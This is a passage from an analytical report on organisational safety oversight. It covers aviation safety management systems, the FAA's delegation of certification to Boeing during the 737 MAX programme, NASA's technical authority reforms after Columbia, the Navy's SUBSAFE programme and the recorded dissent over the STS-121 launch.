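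Later evidence for safety management systems includes reports from companies that adopted one under the FAA's voluntary programme. One said its managers now acted on high-risk problems within hours, and another reported a substantial drop in the main risks it tracked. The FAA calls this evidence anecdotal. Charter and commuter operators, which face a 2027 deadline, could provide better evidence. They had about 43 accidents a year in the period the FAA studied and are adopting their systems at different times, so researchers could compare early adopters with late ones, although the early adopters may already have been safer.

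### Paperwork and judgment

The most common complaint about safety management systems is that companies produce documents instead of thinking. The Nimrod safety case is the worst example, but the problem also occurs in civil aviation. On 2 January 2023, two sightseeing helicopters from the same company collided on Australia's Gold Coast, killing four people. One was taking off from a landing pad at a theme park, and the other was coming in to land nearby. The company had used its process for managing changes before reopening the pad. *Approach to SMS in AO-2023-001* (Ayre, 2025), a presentation by an ATSB investigator, reports that this process did not consider how the change would affect the company's existing flights, and that nobody formally examined where the flight paths crossed.

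Defenders of safety management systems reply that these are examples of poor implementation. A researcher on safety culture told Canadian MPs, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that a system's effectiveness depends on the maturity of the organization's safety culture. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that these systems work hard to test, because defenders can blame the culture whenever a system fails and still credit the system when it succeeds. It also weakens the case for a legal mandate, since a regulator can require a company to assess its risks but can't make its staff care about the results.

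After the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that there were none. These changes would not have guaranteed that somebody found the hot pipe, but an unresolved hazard is harder to hide in a short document.

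The ATSB is studying common problems with safety management systems, after several investigations found significant problems in how airlines and other operators set them up and used them (ATSB's *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*). The ATSB had not published a final report by June 2026, so American operators may have to declare their compliance before they can learn from the findings.

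## Delegated safety authority at Boeing and the 737 MAX

The safety staff who support an airline's accountable manager work only for the airline. At American aircraft manufacturers, some engineers also act for the regulator, the FAA, in deciding whether their employer's designs comply with the agency's rules. The work requires their signature, but their employer pays them, and its delivery dates may depend on their decisions.

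About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority while the company was developing the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling jet. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail what went wrong. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

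### Why the FAA delegates

A manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA to approve each design and an airworthiness certificate to confirm that each aircraft is fit to fly. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of the checking for both, and it has relied on delegation for more than 50 years. Regulators in other countries also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best.

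The FAA also has few staff of its own. The office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff in 2019, according to an international panel of aviation regulators that reviewed the MAX. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work.

The FAA intended to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and concentrate on anything novel or critical to safety. In practice, manufacturers came to do most of the certification work. The House committee cites FAA data showing that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

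### From individual designees to a company unit

The FAA used to appoint designees one at a time. Some were independent consultants, and others were employees paid by a manufacturer. An FAA contact oversaw each designee's work. A former Boeing safety engineer who served under both this system and its replacement told The Seattle Times that under the earlier one, designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

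In 2005, the FAA adopted a rule creating the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Under the programme, the FAA delegates authority to a company, which exercises it through a unit of its own employees. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009, according to Aviation News Online's *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*.

At the time, Boeing chose the members of its unit with little involvement from the FAA. The members' managers and advisers handled most communication with the agency, partly so that fewer questions would reach FAA specialists. Members could ask the FAA how to show compliance with a rule, but the international panel found that Boeing's procedures made it harder for them to raise broader concerns.

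Boeing paid its designees under both systems, so pay alone cannot explain why the new one worked worse, if it did. Under the new system, Boeing gained control over who got the job and what the FAA heard from them. The FAA could still remove a member, but the House committee found that it seldom removed designees and that doing so could take years. In one case under the old system, the designee's appointment ended more than three years after the agency first had concerns.

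By 2015, before the MAX flew, the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, over matters such as badly shaped fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. The FAA settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke the agreement. One condition was that the two most senior people in Boeing's unit, who were already supposed to be representing the FAA, would not advocate for the company.

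### The MCAS software

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It fitted larger engines to the existing 737. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Engine thrust could push the nose up further and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules require a smooth response.

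Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail. It activates when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. The original design worked only at higher speeds, during manoeuvres rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. MCAS could activate repeatedly, so the total movement could be much larger.

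The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Birds and airport equipment sometimes damage these sensors. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a high angle, the software would push the nose down during normal flight and keep doing so unless the pilots worked out how to stop it.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military refuelling aircraft. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once each time it activated, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

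### What Boeing's delegated engineers knew

Boeing had evidence from the beginning that MCAS could be dangerous. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated erroneously, and called the result "catastrophic". From 2015, an internal design document included this test, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. Several of the delegated engineers knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.

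In 2013, a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the software. The minutes record a worry that presenting it as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". One of the programme's main goals was that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training. The group decided to use the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. They asked a delegated engineer whether this was acceptable, and the engineer said it was.

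Boeing later told the House committee that it had never hidden MCAS, and had repeatedly identified it to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that some of Boeing's communications had done this, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But the engineer's job was to protect the FAA's interests, and the plan's stated purpose was to avoid closer scrutiny.

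Another exchange is harder to attribute to a lack of courage. In December 2015, a delegated engineer asked colleagues in an email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The following June, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated MCAS activations, the same engineer asked for a further investigation. Boeing's specialists concluded that pilots could manage with familiar techniques and that the design did not violate any requirement, and they made minor adjustments. That month, an adviser in the unit also asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

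The engineers had identified the fault that later caused both crashes, but they took their questions to the system's designers and accepted the answers. Their power to withhold a signature was of limited use because it concerned compliance with the rules, and an engineer who thinks a design is dangerous but cannot name a rule it breaks has weaker grounds for refusing. Boeing also treated the absence of a violation as a reason not to tell the FAA.

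### What the FAA knew

The MAX's senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. One of them, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, did not know that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

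Some FAA test pilots knew about the redesign and took part in flights it affected, but they did not tell the officials responsible for pilot training or the office that oversaw Boeing's unit. Boeing would have alerted that office by updating the certification plans, but it did not update them. The training officials and the oversight office found out about the redesign only after the first crash.

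Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work. In 2013, it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91. The agency had initially kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017, it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but in the same decision let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March. Boeing's engineers took over this part of the review in the last few months before certification, when refusing approval would have been most disruptive.

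The international panel thought that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a detailed review of an unusual feature. This would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

Such judgments are easier to make after two crashes. Experts consulted by a committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed said the MAX would not have been safer if Boeing had sought approval for an entirely new design instead of an update to one from 1967. An engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because approval as an update had exempted the aircraft from many newer safety rules.

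### The crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali replaced a sensor on a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The new sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches the crew had used to regain control.

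The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta with the same sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing 189 people. Boeing told airlines about MCAS on 10 November. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after every other aviation authority had done so.

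Poor maintenance and record-keeping at Lion Air contributed to the first accident. But aircraft designers expect parts to fail and mechanics to make mistakes, so FAA guidance is that no single component failure should cause a catastrophe. Boeing had not rated a false activation of MCAS as dangerous enough to need a second sensor, and it assumed that pilots would respond in time. After the crashes, it changed MCAS to use both sensors.

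### Pressure on the delegated engineers

In November 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX, Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers about pressure. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and the MAX's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, knew about the survey but told the committee's staff that undue pressure was not a significant issue.

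The committee also stated the main result more strongly, saying that 39% had experienced undue pressure, but the milder wording is safer to rely on. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to answer the survey, or too nervous to answer it. The survey also cannot show how often pressure changed a decision, or whether the FAA's individual designees had felt less of it. The second figure may be more useful, because it suggests that a company that waits for formal complaints will hear about only some of the pressure.

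The House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much authority, and that Boeing's delegated engineers were "impaired from acting independently of the company". The committee blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise.

The Transportation Department's inspector general, whose office is less political than a congressional committee, reached similar conclusions in February 2021. The office's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the agency had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. Its guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in old designs.

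According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the auditors also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were "adequately independent". The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. It had already made some changes, but the inspector general thought much work remained, as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

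### The 2020 reform act

By then, Congress had passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which gave the FAA back some control over appointments. A company still selects the members of its unit, but since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each of them. Under the act, a company also may not prevent members from talking to FAA staff.

The act makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and the supervisor can be personally fined. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning duties that conflict with that work. Penalizing the person who applies the pressure protects unit members more directly than a general promise of independence would.

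The company still pays the members and decides their promotions. The ban is also aimed at managers who threaten engineers, but colleagues reassured the engineer who asked about the sensor, and nobody had to make a threat. The right to talk to the FAA would have been more relevant in that case, but only if the engineer had still been worried afterward.

### The door plug and the expert panel

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts holding this "door plug" in place to open it for a repair, and had not put them back. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

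The accident weakens the case for simply returning the power to issue airworthiness certificates to the regulator. The FAA had issued all certificates for new MAXs itself since 2019, including this aircraft's. An inspector examining a finished aircraft cannot easily see bolts behind the cabin wall, whether the inspector works for the FAA or Boeing.

Seven weeks later, the FAA published the report of an expert panel that the 2020 act had required. The panel examined safety culture, safety management systems and delegation at manufacturers of large aircraft, focusing on Boeing. It reviewed 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, seven surveys and more than 250 interviews, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024). Its members came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, unions and manufacturers, including Boeing. Another member was Javier de Luis,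 an aerospace lecturer whose sister died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*).

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and gave the company six months to prepare a plan, as The Air Current reported. Some interviewees, including members of the delegated unit, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation (quoted in TipRanks' *FAA releases safety report on Boeing, finds disconnect*), even though the law against interference had been in force for about three years.

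The panel also criticised Boeing for giving too little weight to human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports that before 2018 the company had reduced its number of human factors engineers. MCAS depended on an assumption about how pilots would react, so human factors specialists were the colleagues a delegated engineer most needed to consult.

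### Penalties and the return of Boeing's powers

The FAA was slow to punish anyone over MCAS. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the congressmen who led the House investigation, complained to the inspector general that the agency was reluctant even to consider civil penalties. The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. In November 2025, after Boeing reached a new agreement with the department, a judge dismissed the charge against the company.

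In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September, it proposed fining the company $3.1 million for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA alleged that a Boeing employee outside the delegated unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

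If the allegation is correct, the member recognised the problem, unlike the reviewers of MCAS, and the employee did what Congress had tried to prevent. The proposed fine of $3.1 million was small for Boeing. In 2018, its best year, the company made a gross profit of nearly $20 billion, or about that much every hour and a half.

Later that September, the FAA began returning a different power to Boeing, the right to issue airworthiness certificates. Boeing had lost this right for the MAX in 2019, after the second crash, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. The FAA now let Boeing's staff issue the certificates in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issued them in the others. The two groups produced similar findings, and in July 2026 the agency announced that Boeing could issue all of these certificates from the following week (Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can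 resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said government inspectors would now be able to look for defects earlier in production. By then, the agency had raised the limit on MAX production to 47 a month.

Comparing the two groups week by week was a sensible test, and few other safety authorities have faced one like it. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them and may have been more careful because of it. The test also covered only the inspection of finished aircraft. It would not have detected a flaw like the one in MCAS, which was part of the approved design and therefore in every MAX built to that design.

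Boeing's delegated engineers continue to work on new designs. On 20 October 2026, after years of delays, the FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The approval triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

### Could the FAA do the work itself?

The main defence of delegation is that the FAA could not manage without it. The agency has had trouble keeping the engineers it already has. To replace Boeing's 1,500 delegated engineers, it would have to hire specialists in fields from software to hydraulics, many of them from the manufacturers, and keep their knowledge up to date after they stopped designing aircraft.

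Defenders of delegation can also point to the safety record. Only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were doing most of their own certification. This is reassuring about the whole system, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic control, but it is weaker evidence about delegation, because many of the aircraft in service had designs that predated company-run units and the record excludes both MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

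Unions representing FAA staff warned about Boeing's unit in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They argued that expecting a company with a large financial incentive to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature". They wanted FAA engineers to check more of the work before certification because they thought later audits would probably miss unsafe features.

More FAA involvement alone would not have been enough. The agency set nine special conditions for the 787's lithium batteries, but two batteries overheated in January 2013, and regulators grounded the aircraft. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had been incomplete and that the FAA had not noticed. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

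FAA employees described the same pressure in a survey the agency commissioned in 2019. In the branch responsible for certification, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff invited responded, so the percentages may not represent the rest, but engineers employed by the government can evidently still feel pressure from the manufacturer's deadlines.

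A smaller reform would be to require delegated engineers to tell the FAA about serious doubts even when a design breaks no rule. The question about the single sensor would then have reached someone outside Boeing almost three years before the first crash. But 1,500 engineers have many doubts, most of them unfounded, and the FAA had 24 engineers to read them. Boeing's managers and advisers filtered these questions partly for that reason, and an FAA office of the same size would soon have to filter them too.

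## NASA's technical authority after the Columbia accident

Boeing's delegated engineers had weak grounds for refusing a dangerous design if it broke no rule. NASA had requirements that the space shuttle often failed to meet, but the managers who had to keep it flying on schedule could waive them. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. NASA then gave the power over waivers to a technical authority, a separately funded line of specialists.

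### One programme with all the powers

A piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. The shuttle programme held "all authority and responsibility" for schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers, so its managers could trade one against another without asking anyone outside the programme. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

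By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA routinely waived safety requirements. Its list of possible failures included 4,222 that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and managers had waived the requirements for 3,233 of these. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a part, so a waiver was not reckless in itself. But more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

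The safety staff lacked the independence to object. NASA's programmes bought safety services from the agency's regional centres, so the shuttle programme decided how much safety work it wanted and paid the people who did it. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The safety staff at the meetings about Columbia's damaged wing were largely silent.

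Outsiders had been telling NASA for 17 years that its safety staff needed more independence. After the shuttle Challenger broke up during launch in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left most safety staff dependent on programmes and centres for their funding. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990. In 2002, a task force proposed requiring three approvals for a launch, one of them from an independent safety group. The Columbia board did not think this a perfect solution, but agreed that someone independent should be able to halt launch preparations.

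### How foam became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger accident and described a process she called the normalization of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture can cause departures from safety rules to become ingrained in an organisation. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. Vaughan later advised the board that investigated the Columbia accident, which found the same process in both accidents.

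The shuttle's design specifications did not allow hot gas to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, or foam to hit the shuttle. When each happened anyway, engineers analysed the damage, judged it tolerable, and let the shuttle fly again. That first decision set a precedent, because the next incident was then within NASA's experience, and every safe landing seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage occurred, engineers added it to the range they considered acceptable, though they had never established why the damage was happening.

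The clearest warning before the Challenger accident came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights and hot gas got past the first O-ring in a booster joint and reached the second. Engineers wanted to test how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority. A year later, on the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters again predicted severe cold, and engineers at the booster's manufacturer recommended a delay. NASA managers challenged the recommendation over the phone. The manufacturer's managers then voted without the engineers and withdrew it.

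Columbia's history was similar. Foam had come off the fuel tank's bipod ramp on about a tenth of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Managers expected to replace damaged heat-resistant tiles after each flight and budgeted for it, so they came to see foam loss as a maintenance cost. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this incident a lower classification than earlier ones. The deadline they set for a fix was after the next launch, and they later moved it past Columbia's flight as well.

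While Columbia was in orbit in 2003, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused and told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could not do without the pictures. As with Challenger in 1986, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

Hindsight makes the pattern look more obvious than it was. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers saw the incidents one at a time, often with several trouble-free flights in between. NASA did stop launches, sometimes for months, when a fault could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle.

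The booster engineers wrote increasingly worried memos before Challenger, but the board found no similar series of memos about foam. A safety authority with the right to overrule managers would have been useful in 1986, when engineers disagreed with them, but it would have done little about the foam before Columbia's last flight, because hardly anyone had objected. Addressing the foam problem required somebody outside the programme to look for trends.

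### The board's recommendation

The board's recommendation R7.5-1 told NASA to establish an independent technical engineering authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. At a minimum, the authority was to:

- develop and maintain the technical standards for every part of the shuttle programme
- be the only body that could grant waivers to them
- analyse trends and risks, from individual subsystems up to the whole enterprise
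- own the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards
- analyse how hazards in different parts of the shuttle could combine
- decide what counted as an anomaly
- verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch
- approve the plan for recertifying the shuttle if it was to fly beyond 2010

Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". A separate recommendation would give the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct command of the shuttle programme's safety staff.

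Most of these duties address something that went wrong with Columbia. If someone outside the programme had decided what counted as an anomaly, the programme could not have downgraded the foam strike of October 2002 on its own. Trend analysis might have connected incidents that engineers had examined separately. The duties also make the authority the owner of the requirements, so a programme manager who wants to relax one has to convince the authority. A visiting inspector would instead have to persuade people who know more about the shuttle.

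The recommendation did not cover what should happen if the head of NASA disagreed with the authority, a question that came up within three years.

### The submarine model

The board's main model was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Sullivan (2003) explained it to Congress that October in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. The Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks to bring the submarine up.

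Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. It found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, Thresher would have gone to sea with more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking.

SUBSAFE divides responsibility between three groups. Programme managers run the construction and maintenance of submarines, including cost and schedule, but cannot relax a safety requirement. The technical authority sets the requirements and must approve any departure from them. Its experts each hold a warrant, a formal grant of authority over one technical field, and answer for their decisions. A safety and quality office audits everyone's work.

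Before a submarine goes to sea, its programme manager collects records showing that the critical work met the requirements. The Navy will not certify even a good weld if its record is missing. Two independent groups, the technical authority and the safety office, must approve the records before a senior official certifies the submarine. That official must also confirm that everyone concurs and that any dissent has been discussed and resolved. For a new submarine, the official is the executive in charge of submarine programmes, who also has a schedule to meet.

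Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the early boats were primitive and the loss rate would probably have fallen anyway. Sullivan was also not a neutral source, since he ran the directorate that set the requirements, though a lost submarine is difficult to hide.

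He acknowledged problems in the 1980s, when reviewers found complacency after years of success and people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy did not make the safety and quality office independent until 1985, 22 years after the loss of the submarine Thresher. The Navy now requires staff to listen each year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

NASA was already studying the Navy's submarine programme before the Columbia accident. The *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), written jointly with the Navy and dated four weeks before Columbia's launch, listed the programme's main features, including few waivers, a central technical authority and a separate organisation to verify compliance.

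SUBSAFE was hard for NASA to copy. Its one narrow purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and get it back to the surface, and the Navy applies it to a fleet of fairly similar vessels. The board repeatedly pointed out that the shuttle was still an experimental vehicle. It could not have flown without a great many waivers. A rule that departures from requirements must be exceptional is easier to keep when the design can meet those requirements.

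### From one authority to three

In May 2004, NASA's chiefs of engineering and safety were still working out the details of the agency's technical authority, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). NASA had already opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a team of specialists who investigate technical problems on request. In its first six months, the centre handled 49 requests, some from senior managers and at least two from anonymous informants.

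In 2005, the Independent Technical Authority, modelled closely on the Navy's system, began work under NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese. Scolese gave warrants to senior engineers, each responsible for the requirements in one discipline or system, and programme managers had to ask the warrant holder for any waiver. SpaceNews reported that at a NASA conference that year, a technical assistant on the space station programme told a panel of managers that changes did not necessarily reach people below management level, who might have had no chance to take part in them.

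The chief engineer also commissioned a risk analysis of the new authority. *Modeling, analyzing, and engineering safety culture* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2005) treated NASA as a system of controls and examined how each control could fail. For example, a warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver for lack of time or information. A companion paper by Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, simulated how pressures such as workload and schedule might affect the authority over the years. In most runs the authority kept risk down for a long time, but in the others it did well at first, then lost its influence, and risk rose again.

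A simulation like this depends on its builders' assumptions, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely the bad outcome was. But it shows a plausible way for a reform to fail. When safety staff prevent accidents, the danger seems smaller, and people see less reason to give the staff money and attention. The Columbia board thought something like this had happened to the reforms NASA made after Challenger.

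NASA replaced the structure in 2006, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right. Three technical authorities took over, one each for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Each has a chief at headquarters and extends through NASA's centres to specialists assigned to individual programmes. To depart from a requirement, a programme manager needs the agreement of the authority responsible for it. The manager, however, formally accepts the remaining risk, and if the crew's safety is at stake, the people who will be exposed to that risk must consent to it.

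NASA also set out a formal process for dissent. Anyone who disagrees with a substantive decision can accept it or register a formal dissent. If there is time, both sides then write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, and the next level of management decides. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator, who heads the agency.

The redesign brought the authority closer to the work. Engineers assigned to a programme hear about problems early, whereas the earlier warrant holders worked at a distance and depended on the programme's own engineers for information. David Woods, a safety researcher who advised the Columbia board, has argued that a safety organisation must be independent and also involved in everyday decisions. Three chiefs can now object, and a flight surgeon can raise a concern without going through an engineer.

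NASA gave up the single owner of engineering authority that the board had asked for. That authority now passes through centre directors, who are not responsible for a programme's budget but whose centres may lose work and jobs if the programme ends. The right to dissent is also weaker than the sole right to grant waivers, because a dissenter has to persuade a more senior manager.

### The launch of STS-121

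The system faced a public test in June 2006, when NASA was about to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121, only the second flight since the Columbia accident. On the first, in July 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound had come off the shuttle's fuel tank. NASA removed the part it came from, which left the ice-frost ramps, the foam over 34 metal brackets, as the greatest hazard on the tank. Engineers believed the ramps would shed pieces no heavier than 0.2 pounds, but according to Spaceflight Now they could not prove it.

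NASA tried to redesign the ramps. In a wind tunnel, a large chunk blew off the new version, while the old one shed only a little. That spring, administrator Michael Griffin and other senior managers decided to fly with the old design until engineers had a better one. Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor opposed this, but NASA sent the tank to Florida anyway.

NASA rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", the worst category in its risk matrix, which combined likelihood with severity as an airline's does. The rating meant that the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in the remaining life of the shuttle programme, though not necessarily on this flight. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had flown before with a system formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

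Senior managers had to sign a certificate stating that they concurred with the launch. Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that Scolese and O'Connor both crossed out the words of concurrence and wrote their own by hand. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle". O'Connor was also "no go", because of the ramps. But each added that he would not appeal Griffin's decision. If foam damaged Discovery, its crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them.

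NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported objections from the Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall centres too. Engineers at Marshall, which was responsible for the tank, predicted that the ramps would lose foam four times on this flight.

Griffin thought his staff had rated the risk too high. He also pointed out that the danger was to the shuttle and not directly to the crew, and that NASA had to finish building the station before it retired the shuttle in 2010. Discovery took off on 4 July and came home safely.

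This looks like a failure by the standard of the board's recommendation. The board had wanted an independent authority to verify launch readiness, and the heads of the technical authority and of safety both objected to launching. The man who overruled them was responsible for the schedule and cited it as one of his reasons. The two objectors had also complained months earlier, when there were still options besides flying or delaying.

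O'Connor told reporters that he had voted no partly to make sure that Griffin made the decision himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese was satisfied that everyone had been free to speak. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said they wanted the ramps redesigned before the flight but believed that the crew could return safely. During Columbia's last mission, worried engineers' emails had not reached the managers in charge. For Discovery's launch, the objections were written on the certificate, which NASA put on its website, and Griffin had to explain why he was going ahead.

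The second view is more convincing, with reservations. Scolese and O'Connor used their position to escalate a decision without trying to veto it, and the position served that purpose. No official inside an agency can bind its head unless a law grants that power. But the plan to shelter on the station was less independent of the foam problem than it sounded, because the rescue shuttle would presumably have needed a tank with the same ramps. The safe landing also does not show that Griffin was right. NASA flew 87 missions between Challenger and Columbia without a major accident, and partly because of that record, managers had come to believe that foam was harmless.

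### Starliner

The shuttle retired in 2011, and NASA began to buy flights to the station from private companies. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first carried astronauts on 5 June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams set off on a test flight of one to two weeks. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

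NASA had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner. In August, NASA (2024) announced that it would decide at a flight readiness review, where any formal dissents would be presented and reconciled. Despite rumours of heated arguments and formal dissents, officials said there was nothing to dissent from because there was no consensus yet on what to do with Starliner. The safety chief, Russ DeLoach, was thinking about the shuttle accidents. He said he had been "very hyper-focused lately on this concept of combating organizational silence", The Space Review reported.

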